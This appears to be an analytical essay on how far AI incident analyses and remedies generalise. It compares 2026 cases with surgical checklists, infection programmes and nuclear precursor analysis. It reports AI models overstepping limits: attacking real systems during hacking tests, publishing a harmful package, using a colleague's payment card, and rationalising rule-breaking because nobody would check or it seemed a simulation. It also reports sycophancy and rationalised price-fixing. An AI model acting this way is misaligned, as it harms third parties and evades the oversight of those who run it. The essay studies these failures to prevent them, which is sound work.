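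The cases differ most in the trigger and are most alike, though not identical, in the enabling conditions and the tendency to persist. Opus 4.7 and the two models whose targets had gone down launched their attacks after their work was blocked. Opus 4.7 had by then spent about 1,800 actions on its proper target. But Mythos 5 decided to publish its package within its first 70 actions, and Anthropic thinks a move of that kind may have been the intended solution inside the exercise. A company that looked only at blocked tasks would miss the Mythos 5 incident, which worried Anthropic most.

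Persistence has a different weakness as an explanation, because saying that a model kept going when it should have stopped nearly restates the incident. The explanation is useful only if it predicts something new, and to some extent it does. It predicts that the same models will overstep limits in work unrelated to hacking, and several of them did when Anthropic gave them software and data tasks that they couldn't finish inside their sandbox. It also fits the internal model's readiness to quit once it had a legitimate way to do so.

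The organisational causes look similar too. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, AISI said that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". But the organisations were doing much the same thing in the same few months, with safeguards off for the same reason, so their agreement is stronger evidence about how people ran hacking tests in 2026 than about how they run AI agents generally.

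### The search for a cause in training

An explanation that traced the failure to training would be especially useful to other developers, because they could check whether they had trained their models the same way. Anthropic looked for such an explanation but found no single root cause.

Its researchers found mild biased reasoning in training, where the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. They flagged this in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. The rate should have risen if training had been directly rewarding the habit. In the most common form, about 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that nobody would check whether it had broken the rule.

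The excuse that mattered in the incident, that reckless behaviour is acceptable in a simulation, was much rarer, appearing in about 0.025% of episodes. Most of these episodes were computer-use tasks, and in some of them a design flaw had removed the intended solution. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the environments involved. The excuse appeared more often in the final version of Mythos 5 than in most of the other recent models compared, but less often than in Opus 5, which behaved much better in later tests. So the rate of the excuse in training does not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards.

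Anthropic is more confident about the role of training tasks it left out. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early forms of tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic released the version without those tasks because staff found it much more usable and the measured difference in alignment was small, but it now considers that decision a mistake.

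In a later experiment, the researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of alignment tasks. On a ten-point scale where lower is better, its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the midway version both came from. This is good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't show what caused the biased reasoning. The two original versions also differed in that the released one came from training that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. This could plausibly have encouraged it to continue without asking, though Anthropic doesn't single it out as a cause.

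Another developer can't conclude much about its own models from this. If it has trained them to accept failure, that is only mildly reassuring, since nobody has shown that the same training has the same effect on a different model.

### What recurs across 100 incidents

A larger collection of cases might show which levels of explanation usually apply to other systems. Walsh and colleagues took 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database in which an AI system had caused tangible harm or nearly done so. They sorted the incidents using CAST's distinction between a loss, such as an injury, and a hazard, the dangerous state that leads to a loss.

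Seven kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard covered all 100 incidents. Injuries and property damage were the most common losses. They came mainly from AI systems that move, often because the system failed to keep a safe distance. Decision-support systems in courts, workplaces and social services more often caused people to lose their freedom, income or benefits, usually by imposing a penalty or withholding something.

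Walsh and colleagues add that these losses and hazards are not specific to AI. A human driver can also follow too closely, and a human official can wrongly refuse a benefit. The recurring losses and hazards are therefore useful as a checklist of what to protect against, but they explain little about why a failure happened, because two cars can hit pedestrians for entirely different reasons and still share a loss and a hazard.

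The explanation lies at a lower level than losses and hazards, in what CAST calls unsafe control actions (decisions or commands that create the hazard) and the scenarios that lead to them. After the count, Walsh and colleagues say only that these actions and scenarios may be specific to AI. They later state that some of them recur across AI systems, but this follows their analysis of a single case, the model that chose patients for extra care, and they give no count to support it. They may well be right, since people in many other workplaces probably trust models too much, as some doctors do. But the 100 incidents support recurrence only for losses and hazards.

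### Two failures outside cybersecurity

The 2026 incidents are so similar that any pattern in them could come from their shared setting. Two product failures from 2025 provide a rough check, because nobody had asked the models in those cases to attack anything.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off,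 but the results of formal tests and a trial with users looked good, and OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release.

Other AI systems share this update's tendency toward sycophancy. Two years earlier, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. After the incident, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several developers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, and participants rated the sycophantic answers as better.

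OpenAI's particular mix of rewards, which included a thumbs-up signal, explains why GPT-4o suddenly became more sycophantic, but it can't explain sycophancy in another company's model. The broader explanation, that models trained on human approval get rewarded for flattery, is much more likely to apply elsewhere, because many developers train on some form of human approval and people seem to like being flattered. A developer that didn't use a thumbs-up signal and read only about OpenAI's could have decided that the incident was irrelevant.

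Anthropic had a different kind of failure. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company traced the problem to three overlapping infrastructure faults. One sent some requests to servers configured for a different purpose and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to one model. Another corrupted the output, so the answer to an English question might include a few Thai or Chinese characters. The third came from a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. This bug sometimes made the system skip the most likely next word.

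The model's behavioural tendencies played no part in this. The explanations were far more certain than any in the 2026 analyses, because engineers could find the faulty code or configuration and change it. They apply to very few other systems, but it is easy to tell which ones. Only people who run models on the same chips with the same compiler need to look for the same bug.

The case also shows that similar symptoms can mislead. BYU's *Leaning from failure*, an early account of a project that examined ten published software incident reports, notes that people who write such reports mean different things by a "similar" incident. It may have the same cause, the same symptoms from another cause, the same flaw in another place, or the same demands on the people responding. Anthropic's three faults had similar symptoms but different causes, and their overlap made them harder to diagnose. Another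 company whose users complain about declining quality would have no good reason to suspect any of the three in particular.

Both companies' tests had missed the problem. Anthropic's did again in 2026, when the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. These misses don't show that inadequate testing is the cause all these failures share. Faults that tests catch seldom become public incidents, so almost any collection of incidents will consist of failures that tests missed, whether testing in general is good or bad.

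### Dismissing an incident because the details differ

People can also apply an explanation too narrowly. In *Distancing Through Differencing* (2006), the safety researchers Richard Cook and David Woods described a chemical fire at a high-technology factory. People there knew about an earlier, similar fire at one of the company's plants abroad, but had learned little from it because they blamed it on shortcomings of the foreign plant and its workers. After the factory's own fire, workers on other shifts similarly blamed the failings of the shift on duty. Cook and Woods called this "distancing through differencing", in which people concentrate on how an accident differs from their own situation and so miss what the two have in common.

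In its July account, Anthropic similarly called its incidents "quite different" from OpenAI's and listed four contrasts. It had found the incidents through its own review. Its models had used an open path, while OpenAI's had broken through a barrier. Its failures were closer to operational ones. And its most recent model had stopped when it realised its surroundings were real. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn the third contrast, and its replays had shown that the fourth described a rare outcome. The second is still true, but it concerns how the models reached the internet, not what they did there.

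Unlike the factory, Anthropic responded to OpenAI's incident by searching its own records. Some of the differences it later reported are substantial. Each of its incidents involved a single agent, and it found no attempt to hide evidence or work with other agents. It also tested one apparent difference directly, so that difference deserves more weight than those it only listed. None of its production models attacked in a simplified version of the Hugging Face scenario.

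Readers can also apply an explanation too broadly. After reading the Mythos 5 analysis, someone might set up a monitor to look for dangerous agents persuading themselves that they are in a simulation. That monitor would have found nothing in the early Opus 4.6 incident, where none of the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. It would probably also have missed Opus 4.7, which described its target as real.

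Steel's comparative process tracing suggests a way to avoid both mistakes: ask whether each difference removes a step that the failure needed. Suppose a company dismisses all these incidents because its agents never do hacking exercises. The absence of an instruction to attack is a large difference. Such an exercise, with the safeguards off, was close to a most-likely case for an attack, so attacks there are weak evidence about ordinary work. But the company may still have broken tasks, agents with broad permissions and nobody watching them.

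Some evidence also suggests that biased reasoning can occur outside hacking tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices in a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. During training, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket but had no payment card of its own. It noted that using a colleague's card without clear permission might be financial misuse, then used the card anyway on the grounds that it was only in a sandbox, which was true in this case.

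## Do the remedies work elsewhere?

In September, Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents but kept its main remedy, which was to cut test environments off from the internet. It could do so because a remedy can be right even if the explanation given with it is wrong, and vice versa.

In the 1850s, many officials in London believed that foul smells caused cholera, and the city built new sewers largely to get rid of the stench. The officials were wrong about the smells, but the sewers also kept human waste, which did spread the disease, out of the drinking water. London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, struck a district that the new sewers did not yet serve.

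People can also understand a failure well and still be unable to stop it. Hospitals know how dirty hands and equipment infect patients, but they have struggled for decades to get every doctor and nurse to act on this every time. Researchers have measured two remedies for this kind of problem in enough hospitals to show how a remedy that works well in one place can work less well when other hospitals adopt it.

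### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Most are simple, such as checking the patient's identity or counting the sponges. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested it at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half between the 3,733 patients who had operations before the hospitals adopted the checklist and the 3,955 who had them afterwards.

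Health systems adopted the checklist quickly. From July 2010, the Ontario government made hospitals publish how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, from three months before and three months after the hospitals adopted the checklist.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
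|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| The four in high-income countries | 0.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Both changes in Ontario could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, so the checklist may have saved some lives there, but they rule out anything close to the original halving. They also rule out a fall of much more than a tenth for complications.

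One possible reason is that Ontario's patients had less to gain. A fifth of Ontario's operations were on eyes, and about 61% were day cases, compared with roughly a tenth in the eight hospitals. But the easier operations can't be the whole reason, because deaths among patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could also be chance.

The main objection to the study was that Ontario's surgeons hadn't really used the checklist, though almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote the editorial published with the study, doubted those figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. There are good grounds for doubt. Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the safety steps themselves, and staff carried out all six for only 56.7% of patients with the checklist,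 up from 34.2% without it. In Ontario, a coordinator typically recorded only whether the team had completed the checklist. The reported figures also date from 2013, more than two years after the last hospital introduced its checklist, so they are weak evidence about the months that Urbach and colleagues studied.

The eight original hospitals each had a local researcher leading the project, support from management and a full-time data collector, and each tried the checklist in no more than four operating rooms. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals also ran some kind of training or special programme, but Urbach and colleagues point out that other studies had matched the original results only when they included team training or a wider set of safety measures. Even team training does not guarantee those results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies,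 includes an American study of 6,935 patients whose surgical teams received training and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths did not fall.

Neither of the two main studies had a control group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals may have contributed to the original result. If Leape is right, though, Ontario's result reflects the effect of ordering hospitals to use the checklist more than the effect of the checklist itself. That still leaves a problem for a health minister, who can issue orders but can't supervise every operating room. Kenya's contract-teacher program had the same problem, because the ministry could copy the charity's contract but not the conditions that made it work.

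### Matching Michigan

The second remedy was a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes that staff insert into a large vein. It ran in 103 Michigan intensive care units, which had 85% of the state's intensive care beds, according to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*. Staff followed five practices, including washing their hands, disinfecting the skin with chlorhexidine and removing lines that patients no longer needed. Infections fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of line use to 1.4.

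England copied the programme in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011, under the name *Matching Michigan*. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 per 1,000 days to 1.48, but the programme may not have been the cause. The units joined in four groups, one after another, and infections fell just as fast in the groups that were still waiting. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care also fell, although the programme did nothing about those.

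Nobody can say with confidence that the programme caused the improvement. The waiting units were imperfect controls because they had heard about the programme and may have started early, so its true effect may be larger than it appears. Michigan had no waiting groups. But a later randomised trial in other hospitals found that those using the programme improved faster than the general trend, so the original effect was probably real.

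For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were taking part in the programme. In one of the 17, staff said the programme had transformed their work. In five it had boosted efforts already under way, and in the other 11 it had changed little.

Much of the difference from Michigan was due to timing. The recommended practices had already been government policy in England for two years, and one consultant said the only new thing was basically wearing a hat. In another unit, somebody had crossed out the title on the programme's file and written "Exceeding Michigan". Even the two units outside the programme were using the practices widely.

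The English programme also left out much of what may have made the Michigan programme succeed. Michigan's teams met at residential workshops every six months and spoke regularly by telephone, and a university and the state's hospital association ran the project. English teams got two training events, and the organisers dropped the telephone meetings because so few people joined. A government agency ran the English programme, which led some staff to see it as one more order from above. Staff were supposed to go through the checklist while inserting a line, not fill it in later as an audit. Only eight of the 17 units understood this, and only two always used the checklist that way.

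Staff in the transformed unit had not realised how high their infection rate was until they began collecting data. A young consultant persuaded colleagues to act, and had senior nurses watch the insertions and interrupt anyone who made a mistake, including consultants. The unit's infections fell to zero. Some other units also found high rates, but their staff dismissed the figures as bad data.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues were not entirely independent, because one of them had been the programme's clinical lead. Nobody had observed the Michigan units in the same way, so their account of what England left out depends on a theory that researchers developed after the Michigan project ended. Their study is still a useful warning about copying the visible parts of a remedy, and it shows how easily people can credit a copy with an improvement that was already happening.

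### What the AI remedies depend on

No one has yet tested an AI remedy in 101 organisations, or in four groups with some waiting to receive it. Most of the evidence comes from developers testing their own models. How far that evidence applies elsewhere depends on what each remedy needs to work, which differs considerably among the four main kinds.

Isolating a test environment doesn't require a theory of why a model misbehaves, but someone has to do it properly. Anthropic had always intended its test environments to be offline, so the remedy already existed on paper, much like Ontario's checklist. The company has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The barrier must also be strong enough to contain the model, and OpenAI's was not. Isolation also suits only work that an agent can do offline, which includes many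 tests but not booking flights.

Changing the instructions takes little work, but the effect depends on how the model interprets them. A forceful note prohibiting access stopped Opus 4.7 from touching the real company's systems in every replay. But in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions outside the task's stated scope in most runs. Biased reasoning can lead a model to break even an explicit rule. In tests designed to provoke such reasoning, one argument was that publishing a harmful package to a public registry didn't really count as attacking the registry. An instruction that worked on one model is therefore worth trying on another but may not work, and a company can test it on its own model without the developer's help.

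Retraining has the best experimental support of the four remedies, even though Anthropic never found a root cause for the behaviour it was trying to fix. Anthropic trained a copy of Mythos 5 on a wider range of alignment tasks, and the copy showed less biased reasoning than the released model. The researchers had kept the test scenarios out of training, so the copy couldn't have learned the answers. Both models came from the same midway version, so comparing them gives much better evidence than comparing an old model with a new one, which would have the same weakness as the English infection figures.

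It is less clear how much harm the training would prevent. The test scored reasoning, and a better score may not mean proportionally fewer attacks. Opus 4.7 had a slightly worse average score for biased reasoning than Mythos 5, but it took severely harmful actions far less often in the hacking exercise. Mythos 5's greater ability may explain part of that gap. The reasoning score, a bit like Ontario's compliance figures, measures something that ought to lead to safety rather than safety itself.

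Anthropic also tries to remove training tasks that a model can pass by cheating. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The only model that attacked the simulated Hugging Face was the one the company had deliberately trained to cheat, which suggests that a lot of bad training is dangerous. Another developer can't infer from this how much safer its model would become if it removed a few flawed tasks. A company that only rents a model can't use either kind of retraining and has to wait for the developer to do it.

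Monitoring works only if the monitor detects the problem and a person or automatic control stops the agent in time. When Anthropic checked several monitors against its past incidents, they caught some and missed others. This was a fairly easy test because the company already knew what had gone wrong. Whether a monitor is practical also depends on the setting. Two of the monitors are not used during hacking tests because they raise so many alarms there, but in an office the same alarms might be rare enough for someone to investigate each one.

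### Lessons that nobody applies

All of this assumes that an organisation carries out its chosen remedy. Software companies have written incident reports for much longer than AI companies, and their experience isn't encouraging.

Sillito and Pope (2024), in *Learning From Lessons Learned*, analysed 13 published incident reports from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack. The reports listed 50 lessons, of which 29 had at least one planned action attached. Some of the other 21 may have had actions recorded elsewhere, or may have been meant only to guide later decisions. One person Sillito and Pope interviewed thought it unreasonable to expect a team to complete every action it had planned after an incident, and another had seen fixes cause new incidents.

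Sillito and Pope begin with a lunch in 2018, where engineers at a large technology company were discussing a failure that had affected millions of users. A configuration change had triggered it, as often happened there, and the official report had summed up the lesson as "configuration is code". The engineers couldn't agree on what this meant in practice. They designed a tool to manage such changes across the whole company, and one of them sent the design to management, but five years later nobody had started building it.

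For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre, which they chose because they expected it to be good at learning from failures. None of the ten described a formal process for doing so, and all of them had seen the same kinds of failure recur. Half said that their teams didn't write lessons down. Written lessons were scattered across meeting notes, a bug tracker and a wiki that people found hard to search.

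The engineers mostly asked the most senior person in the department. That engineer recalled a distraught project manager calling to say that a satellite wouldn't start. The engineer recognised the fault at once, because someone had fixed it three months earlier. The same engineer had also written questionnaires to help teams learn from failures, but none of the other nine mentioned them. Asking a senior colleague relies on people staying, and one interviewee said that someone joined or left every six months.

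Five more interviews, at four organisations in fields such as defence, healthcare and car making, produced much the same complaints. Everyone blamed a lack of time, though several of the space engineers admitted that repeating old mistakes also took time. Fifteen interviews can't show how common the problem is, and two of the ten space engineers co-wrote the study. But people have little reason to exaggerate their own department's failings to a colleague.

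There were exceptions, such as one team at the space centre whose engineers turned a recurring problem into a written guideline. New members followed it, and the problem did not return. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, describes a company that used its incident reports more to work out what people had misunderstood about their own systems than to record fixes. The article's author watched 12 engineers there for three months. In an industry survey, by contrast, 91% of respondents had said that the core purpose of such reports was to record fixes.

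For example, a security team there switched off some options in software the whole company used, and another team's service broke some days later. The discussion revealed that the security team didn't know which versions of its software other teams were running, while a list of fixes might have stopped at repairing the service. The security team began tracking versions and asked teams with old ones what was stopping them from updating. The finding about versions is more useful to an outsider than the repair, since many companies won't know which versions they are running but few will have the same broken service.

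Anthropic has done something similar to the team with the guideline by making simulated versions of the 2026 incidents a standard part of its testing before each release, so the tests don't depend on anyone remembering the incidents. But the company's history also fits the gloomier pattern. It had reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, yet it released Mythos 5 without the training tasks that might have reduced them, partly because it had little evidence at the time that the tasks would help.

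## Can an incident analysis help forecast failures in another system?

Anthropic might have released the other version of Mythos 5 if it had known what this one would do. An incident analysis alone can't provide that foresight, because it describes a failure that has already happened. A forecast also has to account for the times when nothing went wrong.

Suppose a ferry's engine fails mid-crossing, and the owner of another ferry wants to know how likely hers is to fail the same way. Even a thorough accident report on the first ferry doesn't contain the two counts she needs, which are the number of engine failures and the number of crossings in a comparison group, such as all the ferries on that coast. Three failures in 6,000 crossings is a rate of one in 2,000. But if all three happened on old ferries, which made only 1,500 of the crossings, the rate for old ferries is one in 500.

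Counting the opportunities for failure is often the hardest part. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. That gives a rate of one in 69 million, or one in 1.3 million if we count only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. Neither figure is much use for a forecast, because many of those transcripts came from tasks unrelated to hacking. The right denominator is the number of hacking tests with a working internet connection, which must be far smaller.

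### Why database totals are not rates

The incident totals in the two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, are not failure rates. The databases also collect and sort reports differently. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

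Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that an incident count can rise because each use has become riskier, because people are using the systems more, or because more failures are getting reported. They used self-driving cars to test how much this matters, because California requires companies that test the cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

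Monthly incident counts in the AI Incident Database hardly tracked the official collision reports (the correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort the months into phases, such as rapid expansion. The two sets of phases matched barely more often than they would by chance (kappa was 0.06). Some of the mismatch is expected, because a scraped bumper goes into an official report but not into a newspaper. Even so, nobody could have used the database to follow the collision rate.

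The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from 2020 to 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the amount of driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but a trend as strong as theirs would appear by chance about 27% of the time.

Nobody has a measure of generative AI use as good as vehicle mileage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built a rough substitute from public data. Their incident index, which combines news reports, lawsuits, banned accounts and companies' moderation figures, rose to 3.8 times its 2023 level by 2025. Their usage index rose to 19.3 times its 2023 level, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% (3.8 / 19.3 ≈ 0.2).

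Leaving out any one data source changed the size of the fall in the ratio of incidents to usage, but didn't eliminate it. However, the incident index counts events as different as banned accounts and lawsuits, so it's hard to say what it measures. Most of the usage figures also come from consumer products, so the result is weak evidence about agents working inside companies, where failures often stay private. Harm may also have grown while the ratio fell, because the number of incidents nearly quadrupled on these figures.

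Voluntary reports don't solve the problem either. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA warns users of its long-running confidential aviation reporting system not to estimate total frequency or trends from the reports.

### Learning from one event, or none

Organisations often have to prepare for very rare events. *Precluding rare outcomes by predicting their absence* gives three reasons such events are hard to forecast: the causes of one often don't apply to the next, there are too few to check whether they follow any statistical pattern, and models fitted to so few cases tend to underestimate how likely the event is. It proposes studying the conditions under which the event doesn't happen, because those cases are plentiful. For AISI, that would mean examining the 112 runs in which no agent did anything unsanctioned on the internet.

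The best-known work on this problem, *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), describes two strategies organisations use to learn from rare events. The first is to experience an event more richly, by recording more of it and having people with different interests interpret it. The second is to simulate experience, by working out what nearly happened or what could have happened under slightly different conditions. For example, an airline with a sample of zero collisions can still learn from its near-collisions.

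The 2026 investigators used both strategies. They experienced a single attack more richly by reading 1,300 transcripts of it, and they simulated experience by restarting a model 225 times from the same moment.

March and colleagues say that these methods don't guarantee valid knowledge. One difficulty is that a near miss can be read in two ways. When a pilot narrowly avoids another plane, it is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. Experiments on hurricanes and oil drilling have found that people tend to take the reassuring view and prepare less, unless someone describes the near miss as a disaster that almost happened. AISI's incident can also be read both ways, because a human reviewer kept the malicious code out.

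### How likely was something worse?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chooses between the two readings by calculating how close each near miss came to an accident. A review committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its accident precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

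Analysts take a real event, such as a power cut at a plant, and estimate the conditional core damage probability, which is how likely the reactor core was to be damaged given what had already failed. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the usual threshold for a precursor at one in a million, and the threshold for a significant event at one in a thousand.

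On 24 July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply and shut down automatically. Its emergency diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps started as they should. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the probability of core damage at 4 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 250,000.

The real calculation uses a detailed computer model of the plant, but a simplified version with invented figures shows how it works. Suppose that after outside power is lost, all the diesel generators fail one time in 2,000, and that when they do, the remaining ways of cooling the core fail one time in 125. The conditional probability is then 1/2,000 × 1/125 = 1/250,000. The calculation leaves out the chance of losing outside power because the loss had already happened.

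The NRC's programme also scores faults that had no consequences. If a backup generator is broken for three months but is never needed, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage during that time. Anthropic's open internet connection was a fault of this kind. Under the NRC's approach, it would have counted as a hazard in every run where it was open, even when Claude never used it.

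Even here, a simple count of precursors can mislead. The NRC identified 74 between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The count also depends on how a precursor is defined. A transformer failure at the Waterford plant in 2024 had a conditional probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶, higher than that of the South Texas event, but it didn't count as a precursor because it fell below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for events that shut a reactor down. The threshold for these events depends on the plant and can be higher than one in a million.

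AI developers could copy the NRC's question more easily than its calculation. The NRC knows from long records how often generators fail to start. A calculation for AISI's incident would need similar records of how often a volunteer maintainer approves malicious code when several invented people press for it, and nobody has them. AISI's restarts supply one missing figure, the chance that a model goes ahead with an attack it has ready. Testing monitors and reviewers in the same way could supply others. As with fault trees, though, multiplying these figures assumes that the safeguards fail independently.

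Forecasters also have no shared list of AI near misses to start from. Mature high-risk industries have systems for recording near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted one in AI. They describe incident forecasting as established in fields such as aviation and epidemiology, and AI incident analysis as still at an early stage.

### An estimate for a ninth model

Sometimes the comparison group and both counts exist. AISI ran eight models through the same 100 simulated hacking exercises. The models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60%, 32%, 8%, 7%, 1%, 0.3%, 0% and 0% of their runs. Suppose a company wants to guess the rate for a ninth model in the same exercises.

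The mean of the eight rates is 13.5%, far above the median of 4%, because two models account for most of the total. With no other information, 13.5% is a reasonable estimate of the average, but most models will do better and a few much worse.

A beta distribution can describe this kind of spread. It covers rates between 0 and 1, and its shape depends on two parameters, a and b. To fit it by the method of moments, we choose a and b so that its mean and variance match those of the data. With m as the mean and v as the variance:

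a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1

The mean m is 0.135 and the variance v is 0.0467, so a + b = 0.117/0.0467 − 1 ≈ 1.50. Multiplying this sum by m gives a ≈ 0.20, which leaves b ≈ 1.30. The fit looks plausible because it implies that about 42% of models have a rate below 1%, and three of AISI's eight models (38%) did.

If the company then runs its model n times and sees k failures, the new estimate is:

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

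With no failures in 20 runs, the estimate is 0.20/21.5, or about 0.9%. With two failures it is 2.20/21.5, or about 10.2%, which is almost the same as the raw rate of 10% because the starting distribution counts for only about one and a half runs. The other models matter more when there are no failures, because they replace a raw rate of zero, which nobody should believe, with a small positive number. That number is an average, and under this distribution there is still about a one in 20 chance that the model's true rate is above 5%.

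The answer also depends on the starting distribution. The next table compares the distribution fitted to all eight models with two alternatives. The first leaves out the two highest rates: GPT-6 Astra's 32%, because it is hard to interpret, and Mythos 5's, because that model is the reason the test exists. The second ignores AISI's results and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

| Starting distribution | Before any runs | After 0 failures in 20 | After 2 failures in 20 |
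|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to all eight models | 13.5% | 0.9% | 10.2% |
| Fitted without the two highest | 2.7% | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| Every rate equally likely | 50% | 4.5% | 13.6% |

After 20 clean runs, the estimated failure rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 4.5%. Leaving out the two worst models raises the estimate because the other six rates are closer together. The fitted distribution then puts a new model's rate near 2.7%, and 20 clean runs lower that estimate less.

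A more basic weakness is that the method treats the eight models as independent draws from one population. Five came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. The two companies' averages are almost equal, at 13.9% and 13%, but within each company the order of release seems to matter. OpenAI's rates went from 0% to 7% to 32%, while the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 all had rates of 1% or less. A forecaster would probably guess higher than 13.5% for OpenAI's next model and lower for Anthropic's. For a model from a third developer, the evidence is closer to a sample of two companies' training methods than to a sample of eight separate models.

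The estimate also applies only to AISI's exercises, where some models may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. The 20 runs should use 20 different scenarios to keep them as independent as possible.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use test scores in much this way, in place of missing loss records. They doubt that ordinary loss records would stay useful for long, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months.

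### Forecasts made before a release

Anthropic says that its pre-release checks did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as in its incidents. It already knew of milder forms, so it misjudged the severity of the behaviour more than the kind. It now tests for these incidents but thinks gaps probably remain. Such tests are good at predicting a repeat of a known failure but may be much worse at predicting a new one.

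OpenAI has tried to forecast rates of misbehaviour directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their prediction of the new model's rate in real use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the replies users had received, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

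For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time across several releases. In the subset of cases where they could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and the tests 54%.

Williams and colleagues did less well at predicting the rates themselves. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, but even a crude forecast would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A better comparison is with a forecast that assumes no change from the previous model. Their predictions were more accurate than that forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not overall. Their largest error was for a form of cheating they call calculator hacking. They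 predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and there were 35.2, about 21 times as many.

Most of the large errors arose because the simulation didn't reproduce the real system closely enough, especially its tools. Changes in what users asked mattered less. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation, but it also calls for caution about agents, which depend on tools far more than chatbots do. The study also aimed to detect new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least three replies in 100,000. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could be much rarer than that and still matter more than everything the study measured.

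Outsiders can use a version of the method, because Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative forecasts from a public collection of chats. *Alignment Forecasting*, another 2026 project, is harder for outsiders to copy because it requires training data, which a company that rents its model would not normally have. The project tries to predict from that data which bad behaviours a model will pick up. An AI auditor reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on them, which feeds into a statistical forecast.

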